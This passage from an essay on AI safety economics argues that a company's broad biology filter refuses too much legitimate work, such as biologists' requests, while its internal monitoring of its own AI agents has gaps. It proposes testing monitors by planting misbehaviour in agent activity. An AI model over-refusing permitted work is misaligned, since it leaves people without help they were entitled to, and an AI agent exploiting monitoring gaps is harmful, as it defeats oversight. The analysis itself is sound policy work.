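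Both lists can be accurate, and the incentives may help explain why. When a filter blocks a biologist's request, Anthropic may lose a subscription, but the biologist loses the help and patients may wait longer for a drug. Because some of the harm falls on others, the company may refuse too much. But when it slows its own research or restricts its own agents, it bears nearly all the burden while the public gets most of the benefit. We would therefore expect too many safeguards that inconvenience users and too few that slow down the developer. The broad biology filter and the gaps in internal monitoring fit this expectation, though a few cases from two or three companies can't establish a pattern.

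Anthropic could test half of this with data it probably already has, by reviewing a sample of the requests that its biology filter stopped blocking in August. The old margin was wasteful if almost none of those requests were attempts at harm, but not if many were.

Outside assessors could test the other half by secretly planting examples of misbehaviour in a company's internal agent activity and counting how many the monitors catch, then repeating the exercise after the company spends more on monitoring. If the monitors caught many more after a small increase in spending, the company had been neglecting a cheap way to reduce risk. If they caught hardly any more, the remaining gaps would be expensive to close, and a critic would need a different reason to call the spending too low.

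A company that pays for both safeguards could move money between them, which EPA could not do with the phosphorus plants' $45,000. But relaxing a biology filter would free little money or staff time for internal monitoring, because most of the filter's burden falls on the people it refuses. Anthropic would have to fix the two problems separately, and it could start closing its monitoring gaps before anyone decides how strict the filter should be.
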